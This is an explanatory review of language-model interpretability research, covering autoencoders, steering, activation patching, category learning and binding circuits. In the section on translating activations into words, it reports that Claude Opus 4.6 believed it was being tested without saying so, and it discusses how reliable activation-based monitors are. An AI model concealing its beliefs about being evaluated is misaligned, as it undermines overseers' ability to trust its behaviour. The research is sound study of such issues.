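Suppose the autoencoder's features are "cat" (0, 1), "dog" (1, 3) and "plural" (1, 0). It can rebuild *dogs*, (2, 3), exactly as one "dog" plus one "plural", with a total strength of 2. It can also rebuild it exactly as three times "cat" plus two times "plural", with a total strength of 5. The penalty favours the first, which is also the sensible description. (Autoencoders usually give all directions the same length, which would make the totals 4.2 and 5.)

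This example has three features but only two numbers, so the features have to overlap. Superposition is the idea that models fit in more concepts than they have neurons. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives superposition as one likely reason why a single neuron often seems to have several unrelated roles.

If autoencoders recover the concepts a model uses, their features should help detect concepts in difficult conditions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines. They added probes trained on autoencoder features to five ordinary methods and, for each task, used whichever method did best on validation data. With plenty of examples, they selected an autoencoder probe for only 14 tasks, and adding these probes slightly lowered average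 performance. The probes did not improve average performance either when examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. They also showed no advantage in a direct comparison on wrongly labelled data. When the researchers changed the inputs, for instance by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, autoencoder probes often did worse than plain ones.

A sparse autoencoder feature may fit its label by coincidence. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with ones whose core parts were set at random and never trained. The best single feature for a concept predicted it about as well in both. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

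An autoencoder, though, is meant mainly to isolate information in single features that people can inspect and test, rather than to predict a labelled concept. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) explains this difference using a physics model, in which a probe can combine all 256 numbers in an activation to predict one concept. It would be unsurprising if a probe predicted the concept better even when the autoencoder had found real features.

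Some researchers now doubt that the untangling is necessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that the best-known evidence for superposition was misread, and estimates that about 90 percent of the neuron directions in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

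### Translating activations into words

A newer approach is to have a language model describe an activation in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model, one to turn an activation into text and the other to turn the text back into the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. When Anthropic's researchers audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked these cases with other methods.

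Such checks are necessary because the training rewards text that helps to rebuild an activation, whether or not the text is true. A description could also include details that help the second copy but play no part in the model's next step. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that as training went on, the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but contained more unsupported details. Changing the training method slowed the growth of these errors while keeping the gain in usefulness. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended the method to use several layers and positions at once and, separately, modified it to make fewer false claims. They also found that long training could make the descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks.

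Another tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in an activation affect later computation, and uses this estimate to turn the activation into a list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably reveals the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. They present it as preliminary work.

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its plans partly because of these developments. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that the team had moved away from trying to break networks down into parts and explain them completely, which had proved difficult. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The team finds translating activations into text tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on this method, but the team considers these tools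 too unreliable to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. People can learn what a model is representing from a readable description of an activation, but they learn much less about the steps that follow, which they would have to know to identify an algorithm.

### From a concept that is present to one that is used

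All the methods described so far can detect information that a model carries but never uses. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the activation and check whether the output changes.

One option is to erase the concept. In the two-number example, this means moving each activation along the probe's direction until the probe's score is zero. *Cat* becomes (0.4, 0.8), *cats* (0.6, 1.2), *dog* (1.4, 2.8) and *dogs* (1.6, 3.2), and the probe gives every word a 50 percent chance of being plural. If the model now writes "the cats is" but otherwise works normally, it was probably using what the researchers removed.

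If the model still writes "the cats are", the result is harder to interpret. The four points now lie on one line in the order *cat*, *cats*, *dog*, *dogs*. No single cut-off separates singular from plural, but a classifier with several cut-offs could, and so could the model's later layers. A change in behaviour can also be misleading. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

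Researchers can also *steer* a model by adding a concept's direction to its activations. Adding (1, 0) to *cat* gives exactly the activation for *cats*. In a real model, researchers have to choose how much of the direction to add, and a large amount, like that used for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, can produce activations that no normal text would. Steering then shows how a direction can affect the output, which may differ from its effect in ordinary use. Successful steering also doesn't show that a method has found the model's own units, because Shone and Dunlap could steer with single neurons about as well as with trained methods.

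*Activation patching* avoids some of these problems by replacing an activation with one the model actually produced on another input. It works best as a test when researchers can predict the new answer. Lindsey and colleagues ran such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They changed only selected features, which they had found with a method related to the sparse autoencoder.

The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorized a direct link between the two cities. The researchers found features for Texas that were active during the prompt. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and switched on the California ones,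 the model completed the Dallas prompt with "Sacramento". A direct link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced this answer, so the model's intermediate representation of the state must affect the result.

Suppressing other features separated the two parts of the question:

| Change to the Dallas prompt | Resulting answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress "Dallas" | The capital of another state |
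| Suppress "say a capital" | Something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

The model also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so it combined a shortcut with an intermediate variable. The researchers could also swap in places that are not US states, but they sometimes had to activate these features more strongly, which suggests that the mechanism is less suited to those places. Their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about this prompt, but it can't show how often the model reasons this way.

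### Concepts that carry over to new inputs

A concept should also work on inputs other than those in which researchers found it. One of the clearest examples is a pattern that represents a task. When a prompt contains pairs such as *big–small* and *early–late*, a model can infer that it should give the opposite of the next word. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task.

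Researchers first averaged each attention head's output over many prompts for the same task. Next, they took prompts whose examples gave no clue to the task, inserted one head's average output at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. A few heads had a large effect on many tasks. For each task, the researchers added up these heads' average outputs to get one list of numbers, called a *function vector*. When they added this vector to the model's activations during an unrelated prompt, the model tended to perform the task. In prompts with no examples, adding the vector raised the average accuracy of GPT-J, an open model, on six tasks from about 5 percent to more than 50 percent.

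The vector for "give the opposite" can't just contain a particular answer, because it is an average over many word pairs and works on new ones. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) builds function vectors in another way, from attention heads whose outputs during a task differ from their usual average. But a function vector only sets the task. The model still has to get from "hot" to "cold", and it could do so by looking up a stored pair. We would expect it to use lookup for opposites, since no rule derives "cold" from "hot".

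A model can also use some of the same features to represent a concept in several languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, including ones for smallness and for opposites, while separate features helped select the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with ones for synonyms, the model gave a word meaning "small" in the language of the prompt. When they replaced the "small" features with ones for "hot", it gave the word for "cold".

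Anthropic's researchers also compared the features active in paragraphs and in their translations. Translations shared more features than unrelated paragraphs did, especially in the middle layers. Anthropic reported that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The English and Chinese words for "small" have almost no surface similarity, so associations between particular tokens can't easily explain the overlap. The researchers could also replace either the concept of smallness or the operation of taking an opposite while leaving the other in place, which suggests that the two are partly separate.

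Han and colleagues asked whether a model does better on a task when its activations represent that task more distinctly. They used 12 tasks that models had to infer from examples in the prompt. In six, the model had to find the first word of a certain kind in a sentence, such as the first noun. In the other six, it had to combine two five-digit binary numbers using an operation such as AND or XOR. AND puts a 1 wherever both numbers have a 1, so 10110 and 11010 give 10010. XOR puts a 1 wherever they differ, so the same numbers give 01100. Within each group, the inputs looked alike across tasks, so the model could identify the task only from how the answers related to the inputs.

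The researchers took the activation just before each answer and tried to identify the task from the ten nearest activations from other prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, this worked best in the middle layers and improved with more examples. The model also tended to do better on tasks that were easier to identify. Prompts for AND and "noun" formed clear groups, while those for XOR and "adjective" overlapped with prompts whose answers followed no rule. The general trend also appeared in a larger Llama model and in three Gemma models from Google.

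This could be only a correlation, so Han and colleagues changed the activations. They replaced the output of one layer with the average from 100 prompts for the correct task, which raised performance on the word tasks by about 14 percent. Using the average from prompts without a rule lowered it by about 15 percent. The effects on binary arithmetic were much smaller, at about 2 and 6 percent, so supplying the task concept did little to help there. The researchers suggest that the change works less well where the model never formed a distinct concept, but it may also be that the model identified the operation and carried it out badly.

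Han and colleagues also trained either the first ten layers or the last ten on the tasks. With four examples in the prompt, training the early layers gave results about 37 percent better on words and 24 percent better on binary numbers than training the late layers. It also made the tasks much easier to tell apart in the activations, while training the late layers had little effect on this. They conclude that how well a model encodes a concept affects how well it learns from examples. But changing the early layers also changes the input to every later layer, so clearer concepts may not explain the whole gain.

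They describe the later layers as applying a different "algorithm" for each concept. They supported this in a small transformer trained on artificial regression problems by comparing its errors with those of known statistical methods, but they did not trace the corresponding steps in Llama. A pattern for XOR might start a procedure that compares each pair of digits in turn, or it might make the model favour a collection of partial rules and remembered cases. For the function vectors and the features shared across languages, researchers likewise found an implicit concept but did not show which operations the network performs on it or whether these are the same for every input.

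## Do models learn abstract categories, or rely on associations and stored examples?

A model can have an internal pattern for a task such as "give the opposite" and still answer from remembered pairs. Linguists and psychologists have long debated a similar possibility in people. On one account, a learner forms categories such as "verb" or "adjective ending in *-ish*" and applies what it knows about the category to each new member. On the other, the learner stores examples, called exemplars, and compares each new case with the most similar ones. Both accounts can explain how someone turns the invented adjective *friquish* into *friquishness*, since other adjectives in *-ish* also take *-ness*. To tell the accounts apart, researchers need cases where the category and the most similar examples lead to different answers.

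### One invented word, two answers

English often turns adjectives into nouns by adding *-ity* or *-ness*. Adjectives in *-able* usually take *-ity* and those in *-ish* usually take *-ness*, but those in *-ive* and *-ous* vary. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues used this variation to study GPT-J in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (2025). GPT-J's training text, the Pile, is public, and they fitted two simple learners to its adjectives and nouns. The first learner forms rules such as "after *-tive*, add *-ity*" and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The second stores the examples and chooses the ending with the most support among similar words.

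One of the invented adjectives was *pepulative*. The most reliable rule that fits it adds *-ity* after *-tive*, so the rule learner produces *pepulativity*. For a learner that uses stored examples, the answer depends on how it counts them. The Pile has 88 nouns in *-ity* and 27 in *-ness* formed from adjectives ending in *-lative*, so the learner also produces *pepulativity* if each noun counts once. If every occurrence counts, a few common words can outweigh the rest. *Manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times and *manipulativity* only 26 times, and the learner then produces *pepulativeness*. GPT-J also gave *pepulativeness* the higher probability.

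Linguists call these two counts type frequency and token frequency. A "token" here is one occurrence of a word, not a piece of a model's input.

### How well each account fits GPT-J

Hofmann and colleagues tested 50 invented adjectives for each of four endings, using 12 prompts. The table shows how often, in percent, each learner chose the same noun as GPT-J.

| Adjective ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Stored examples, each word once | Stored examples, every occurrence |
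|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| *-ish* | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| *-ive* | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| *-ous* | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The regular endings don't distinguish between the two accounts, because all four learners gave the same answers. On the variable endings, the learner that stores examples and counts every occurrence matched GPT-J best, but its lead was small. On *-ous* it beat the better rule learner by 4.6 percentage points, or about two words in 50. On *-ive* its lead over the rule learner that counts every occurrence was not statistically significant. When each word counted only once, rules fitted GPT-J slightly better than stored examples did. Even the best learner's answers differed from GPT-J's on about three in ten of the words with variable endings, so neither account comes close to fully describing GPT-J's behavior.

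Hofmann and colleagues also tested GPT-J on real words. Some theories of language combine the two accounts, with rules for regular forms and memory for irregular ones. In these theories, a speaker builds a regular noun like *selfishness* afresh each time, so how often the speaker has met it shouldn't matter. The researchers took adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two possible nouns, and measured how much more probable GPT-J made that noun than the missing one. The gap was larger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred at most 10 times. This was true for every adjective ending, including the most regular, and frequency mattered more for endings where *-ity* and *-ness* compete. The researchers concluded that GPT-J handles none of these endings by rule.

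The frequency effect shows that GPT-J retains information about individual regular nouns, but it is weaker evidence about how the model treats new ones. GPT-J could combine a general rule for *-ish* with a stored memory of *selfishness*. It would then still use the rule for *friquish*, which it has no memory of.

When 22 English speakers judged the invented adjectives, their choices best matched a different version of the stored-example account, the learner that stores examples but counts each word once. It agreed with the majority on 76 percent of the *-ive* words and 64 percent of the *-ous* words, compared with 63 and 50 percent for GPT-J and 44 and 40 percent for GPT-4. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the models' lower agreement to their reliance on the frequency of individual words. People can also find a rare word such as *precancellation* familiar because they know its parts, but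 a separate comparison found no advantage for such words in GPT-J.

Models and people may differ less sharply than this suggests. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) describes an artificial-language experiment in which children aged 5 to 7 generalized based on the number of distinct words, while adults seemed to rely on the number of occurrences.

### Which comes first in training?

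A finished model may have both categories and memories of individual words, so another approach is to see which appears first. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, studied copies of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI design, saved at 450 points during training. If the model starts from stored examples, it should learn the peculiarities of single verbs before the behaviour of whole classes, and if it starts from abstractions, it should do the reverse.

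They compared four classes of verb. After "to the", verbs like *give* and *sell* call for a recipient, while verbs like *go* and *walk* call for a place. The other two classes, with verbs like *speak* and *spray*, take "with the". For each verb, the researchers averaged the model's next-word probabilities over many real sentences. They then measured how far apart two verbs' probabilities, *P* and *Q*, were, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

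*D*(*P*, *Q*) = *H*((*P* + *Q*)/2) − ½(*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*))

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The divergence is 0 for identical predictions and about 0.69 for predictions with no words in common. Suppose a model chose only between *family* and *airport* and gave *family* a probability of 90 percent after *give*, 80 percent after *sell* and 10 percent after *go*. The divergence would be 0.01 between *give* and *sell*, and 0.37 between *give* and *go*.

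Jian and Manning counted a class as learned once its verbs were reliably closer to one another than to verbs of the other class. They treated rising divergence among verbs within a class as a sign of learning about individual verbs. For the *give* and *go* classes, the distinction between classes appeared 50 training steps before verbs in the same class began to diverge. For the other two classes, both changes began at the same time.

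Other constructions followed a similar pattern. The model learned which verbs need an object within the first 100 steps, the verb classes after that, and relative clauses such as "the person that they sold the land to" only after about 1,000. It learned relative clauses at different times for different verb classes, rather than as one general rule. The typical *speak* verb began to show the relative-clause pattern at step 950 and the typical *give* verb at step 1,900.

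Jian and Manning tested whether any learner given the same text would separate verbs into classes before distinguishing individual verbs, as GPT-2 did. They built a simple stored-example learner that only counted which words occurred near each verb. In this learner, individual verbs diverged first and classes separated later, so Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction.

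Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, challenged this conclusion by simulating learners that could not form a class, because they estimated each verb's next words only from that verb's own record. One version started with equal probabilities for every word and moved smoothly towards the verb's true probabilities. It showed the "abstraction first" order in 85 percent of 5,400 runs.

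A second version learned from one observation at a time, using the same kind of formula as Jian and Manning's counting learner:

probability of a word = (times seen after the verb + *k*) / (all observations of the verb + *kV*)

*V* is the number of words in the vocabulary (1,000 in the simulations), and a larger *k* makes the learner change its estimates less after each observation. After seeing *public* once, a learner with *k* = 0.001 gives it a probability of about 50 percent, while one with *k* = 1 gives it 0.2 percent. When *k* was 0.1 or less, individual differences appeared before class differences in at least 98 percent of runs. When *k* was 1, class differences appeared first in 70 percent of runs and individual differences in 17 percent.

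Houghton and Kapatsinski trace this to a mismatch between the two tests. The class test compares distances, so it can detect a difference however small the distances are. The test for individual verbs requires the distance to reach a fixed size. A memorizer that keeps all its distances small at first therefore passes the class test first. The simulations used artificial verbs and frequencies, so they don't show that GPT-2 is a memorizer, but they do show that the order in which a model passes the two tests can't rule that out.

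*Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling* (Kapatsinski, 2026) provides better evidence that GPT-2 shares information between cases. Kapatsinski trained GPT-2 on strings of three new symbols. The middle symbol was always X or Y, and the last was A or B. Each first symbol appeared with only X or only Y, which divided the first symbols into two groups. The probability of A depended partly on the group and partly on the first symbol itself.

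After one pass through the strings, GPT-2 made almost the same prediction for every first symbol in a group. By the 20th pass it distinguished between them. A learner with separate records could not have begun this way, because its prediction for a symbol would have reflected that symbol's own history. For rare symbols, GPT-2 also relied more on the rest of the group. This resembles a statistical method called partial pooling, which estimates an average for one case as

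*w* × (the case's own average) + (1 − *w*) × (the group's average), with *w* = *n* / (*n* + *σ*²/*τ*²)

Here *n* is the number of times the case was observed, *σ*² is the variance within a case and *τ*² is the variance between cases. If the two variances are equal, half the estimate for a case seen once comes from the group, compared with a tenth for a case seen nine times. GPT-2 matched the true probabilities best on the 11th pass, when it also behaved very much like the statistical method.

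### Abstract words such as *justice*

Experiments on word endings and verbs concern form and grammar, but a model may also differ from people in what it connects with a word's meaning. According to theories of grounded cognition, people understand words for things they can't see or touch, such as *justice*, through their senses, emotions and social experience. For example, someone may connect *art* with a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) investigated whether language models make similar connections.

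Researchers used language models to repeat two experiments in which people had listed whatever came to mind for a word. In the first, 21 models each gave four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the properties into four kinds: sensory or motor, emotional or internal, social, and verbal associations. For each kind, they then calculated the correlation between the number of such properties people gave for a word and the number the model gave. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

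The best model reached an average correlation of 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In the second experiment, which used different words and categories, the best result was 0.37 and the human figure was 0.92. The models produced too many verbal associations and too few emotions and other internal states. They were much more like one another than like people. Language models did most of the sorting, but when two of the researchers sorted a sample from three leading models by hand, the average correlation hardly changed.

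The models did much better when the researchers named the kind of meaning to judge, asking them to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly they related a word to emotion, colour or morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against an estimated ceiling of 0.87. The choice of words doesn't explain the improvement, because on the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78 percent of the human ceiling when rating and 32 percent when listing.

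Models can use distinctions such as "emotional" or "social" when asked, but on the listing task they mention them for different words than people do. The low correlations on that task therefore don't show that models lack these concepts. Some of the difference may come from the further training that turns models into chatbots, because versions without it were somewhat closer to people.

Chlapanis and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to examine the internals of two of Google's Gemma 3 models. For most of the scales, they found features whose activity correlated with people's ratings at about 0.6 to 0.8. These were the best matches from a large set, so chance could account for part of the fit. Strengthening the "social" feature made the smaller model list 14.7 percent more social properties, and strengthening the "internal" feature made it list 9.4 percent more emotional and internal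 ones, which supports the features' labels. However, some features also responded to words outside their category, and the researchers treat these results as exploratory.

### True in principle or merely true of most

The statements "airplanes have wings" and "airplanes carry passengers" have the same grammar, and both are generally true. But people regard wings as part of what makes something an airplane, and passengers as something airplanes happen to carry. Psychologists call the first property principled and the second statistical. Some have argued that nobody could learn this distinction from associations, because the grammar doesn't mark it.

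Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested whether language models had learned this distinction from text. The work first appeared at a conference in 2024, and the newest model tested was GPT-4. The researchers asked 84 people to rate 208 statements from −3 (completely false) to 3 (completely true), with and without an added reason. "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9 on its own and 2.6 when it began with "because they are airplanes". The same addition reduced the score for "Airplanes have passengers" from 1.8 to 0.6.

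Principled properties also tend to be more common, so a model could appear to represent the distinction when it only represents how common each property is. The researchers measured how similar the internal representations of the noun and the property were in six older models, including BERT and GPT-2. Similarity was higher for principled properties, but this difference largely disappeared once they controlled for how common the properties were. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ratings directly. With the same control, GPT-3.5's ratings barely separated the two kinds of property, while GPT-4's separated them clearly.

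The improvement is hard to attribute to the newer models alone, because the researchers also changed the method. *The Grounding Gap* suggests that a direct question can make a large difference. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so we can't tell exactly which training experience taught the model the distinction.

Later work found signs of the distinction in much smaller models. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, tested twelve models on general statements of this kind, which linguists call generics. All twelve rated properties like laying eggs for ducks as more characteristic than properties like having radios for cars. How characteristic a property was also helped predict whether a model accepted a statement, even after the researchers controlled for how common the property was and how well it distinguished the category. For instance, most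 of the larger models, like people, rejected "Canadians are right-handed", even though the models' answers indicated that most Canadians are.

Abassy and colleagues then steered six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they read the statements, using a separate direction for each factor. Steering towards "characteristic" made all six accept statements more readily, and had a larger effect than steering in a random direction. To check whether the direction simply encoded a higher number on the rating scale, the researchers also tested a direction for "claims too much", where a high rating counts against the statement. Steering towards "claims too much" lowered acceptance in every model.

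These directions behave like implicit concepts, but the models didn't weigh them exactly as some theories say people do. Whether the models accepted a statement depended most on whether they judged it accurate. For example, they represented carrying malaria as a striking fact about mosquitoes, but this hardly affected whether they accepted the statement "Mosquitoes carry malaria."

### Do the findings conflict?

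Partial pooling could produce both the results of Hofmann and colleagues and those of Jian and Manning, although their conclusions sound opposed. Early in training, when a model has seen little of any one word, its predictions would follow the pattern of the word's group. Later, they would reflect how each individual word is used, most strongly for frequent words. The model has no data on an invented word, so it would have to rely entirely on similar words. Whether it uses a broad class or a few close neighbours could depend on how it represents similarity.

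Hofmann and colleagues conclude that language models generalize from how often words occur rather than from how many distinct words there are. But in Kapatsinski's experiment, GPT-2 relied more on a group with more distinct symbols, even after he accounted for how often the groups occurred. The studies used different models and tasks, so the relative influence of these two counts may vary.

The work on meaning concerns a separate problem. A model could have a general category of emotional words and still fail to mention emotions when listing its associations with *justice*. It could also learn that wings are essential to airplanes whether it forms nouns by rule or by comparison with stored words such as *manipulativeness*.

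Houghton and Kapatsinski doubt that the two accounts are always distinct. When a network learns about *give*, it also learns much of what *give* shares with *sell*, so it may have no separate record of the class. This makes it hard to say what a network "stores", but researchers can still test what its answers depend on.

One such experiment would train two copies of a model, with *manipulativeness* and a few other common neighbours of *pepulative* removed from one copy's training text. If close examples determine the answer, that copy should switch to *pepulativity*. If the model uses a rule for the whole class, removing a few words should make almost no difference, because the Pile contains nearly 7,000 nouns formed from adjectives in *-ive*.

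Researchers could also use the same copies to test the category itself. They could look for a pattern that represents "ends in *-ive*" and replace it with the one for *-ish* while the model processes invented words. A shift towards *-ness* of about the same size for every stem would be evidence that the model uses the category, while a shift that depended on the stem's neighbours would suggest that it relies on stored examples. Repeating both tests throughout training would show whether the model moves from one method to the other, which the order of Jian and Manning's two measures could not establish.

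## How do language models apply the same rule to new symbols?

To apply a rule such as "the third item repeats the first" to unfamiliar words, a model has to keep track of which word fills which role. Suppose a network represents *cats* by the numbers (1, 2) and *dogs* by (3, 1), and represents a sentence by adding up the numbers for its words. Then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both come to (4, 3) plus the numbers for *chase*, so the sum doesn't show which animal is chasing the other. Cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*. It also arises in arithmetic, where 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 contain the same symbols in different roles.

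A transformer is partly protected against this because it keeps a separate activation for each position in the text. But it still has to find the right word among several, and its activations also collect information about earlier words, so it needs some way to link each word to its role.

### A circuit with three stages

The ABA and ABB puzzles isolate this problem because the words are random and only their roles matter. Yang and colleagues proposed that Llama3-70B solves them in three stages, with a different set of attention heads for each.

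An attention head compares positions using three lists of numbers. The position that needs information has a query, and each position it can draw on has a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head brings over. Consider this prompt, where the model has to supply the last word:

*lamp river lamp*
*stone cloud stone*
*chair apple …*

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, turn words into roles. At the second *lamp*, the query matches the key of the first *lamp*. The value that the head brings over is mainly the earlier word's place in its example, and not the word itself. The result is a code for "same as the first item", or A. The second *stone* gets the same code.
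2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, predict the next role. They work at the end of the prompt and draw on the last item of each example. Both of these items have the code A, so the heads predict another A.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, turn the role back into a word. Their query contains the predicted role, A, which matches the first item of the unfinished example. The value is the word in that position, *chair*.

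The variable A points to the place where the model can find the word *chair*, rather than containing the word itself. Programmers call this indirection. The same steps would work for any other pair of words.

### Separating the role from the word

To test this proposal, the researchers needed to distinguish heads that carry a role from heads that carry a word. They used activation patching with pairs of prompts like these:

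| Prompt | Examples | New pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | *lamp river lamp*, *stone cloud stone* | *chair apple* | *chair* |
| Different roles | *river lamp lamp*, *cloud stone stone* | *apple chair* | *chair* |
| Different word | *lamp river lamp*, *stone cloud stone* | *apple chair* | *apple* |

The original prompt and the one with different roles have the same answer, and their examples end in the same words. If a head carries only the word, copying its output from the different-roles prompt into the original should therefore make no difference. If the head carries the role, the model should apply the ABB rule to the original pair and answer *apple*, which is wrong for both prompts. The prompt with a different word keeps the rule but changes the answer, so copying from it should affect heads that carry the word but not heads that carry the role.

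Yang and colleagues measured the effect with a *causal mediation score*. If *z* is the raw score that the model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities, and *z*′ is the score after patching, then

*s* = (*z*′(apple) − *z*′(chair)) − (*z*(apple) − *z*(chair))

Suppose *chair* scores 8 and *apple* 5 before patching, and 6 and 7 afterwards. Then *s* = 1 − (−3) = 4, and the model's answer switches to *apple*. If *apple* had stayed at 5, *s* would be 2 and the model would still answer *chair*. A positive *s* therefore means a head shifts the scores in the predicted direction, but not necessarily far enough to change the answer.

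The effects appeared where the proposal predicted. Changing roles had an effect in the early layers at the last item of each example, and in the middle layers at the end of the prompt. Changing the word had an effect in later layers at the end of the prompt. Relatively few of the model's 5,120 heads were responsible for each effect.

The researchers also checked which positions these heads attended to. The symbol abstraction heads mostly attended from the last item of an example to the first item in ABA puzzles and to the second in ABB puzzles. The other two kinds also attended to the expected positions. The pattern for the first two kinds was clearer in the second example than in the first, which suggests that the model benefits from having already seen one example.

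Another test compared the heads' outputs across prompts. If an output represents a role, it should be similar whenever the role is the same, whatever the word. If it represents a word, it should be similar whenever the word is the same. The table gives the correlation between the observed similarities and each of these predictions:

| Attention heads | Prediction from roles | Prediction from words |
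|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The symbol abstraction heads mainly represent roles, but they retain some information about the words. Part of their output may still be independent of the words. A classifier that learned to tell ABA from ABB using one set of words was more than 98 percent accurate on a completely different set, both for these heads and for the symbolic induction heads.

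Puzzles with four items, such as AABA and ABCB, showed more clearly how the middle stage works. The queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads represented an item's position in its example better than they represented the role before it. The heads therefore seem to look up which role filled the same position in earlier examples, which is simpler than working out how a sequence of roles continues. If so, this method should work less well when the new case has a different layout from the examples.

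### Are these heads necessary?

Patching shows that the heads can influence the answer. To see whether the model needs them, Yang and colleagues disabled heads one after another, starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero for all three kinds of head. When they started with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to disable almost all the heads in the model to get the same result.

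The loss of accuracy when the symbolic induction heads are disabled is strong evidence that the model depends on them, but it doesn't by itself show that they carry out this particular procedure. They are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, the activation patterns that set a task such as "give the opposite" (the correlation between the two measures was 0.86). Disabling them could therefore lower accuracy by damaging the model's general ability to learn from examples. The patching experiments are more specific because they test a prediction about which wrong answer the model will give.

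Yang and colleagues repeated the patching on 12 other models. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were nearly perfect with ten examples and had all three kinds of head, in the same order. The four GPT-2 models did badly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads, although they had heads that passed the tests for the other two stages. GPT-2 is older and smaller than the others and was trained on different data, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.

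Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* tracks the same three stages in three model families as the number of examples increases. The circuit was working before the models became accurate, and the contributions of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. Patching activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised one-example accuracy from 17 to 88 percent. Patching the middle stage also worked between prompts with no words in common, as it should if this stage carries roles.

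### Labels that link words in a text

The last stage of the circuit works only if the model has linked role A to the word *chair*. Yang and colleagues assumed that the model makes this link by adding a code for the role to the activation at the word's position, but they didn't test this directly. They based the assumption on *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied short texts about where people live. One text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, a model has to link Bob to Thailand and not to France.

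Feng and Steinhardt found that LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, adds a matching label, or *binding identifier*, to the activations of words that belong together. *Alice* and *France* both get label 1, and *Bob* and *Thailand* both get label 2. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country with the same label, *Thailand*, and answers "Bangkok".

The researchers estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over many texts. They then added this difference to the activation for *France* and subtracted it from the one for *Thailand*, which swapped the countries' labels without changing the countries. If the model uses the labels, it should now place Bob in Paris. Swapping the people's labels should have the same effect, and swapping both should restore the original answers. The table shows how often, in percent, the model gave the answer that matched the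 text:

| Labels swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Countries | 0 | 3 |
| People | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 97 | 99 |

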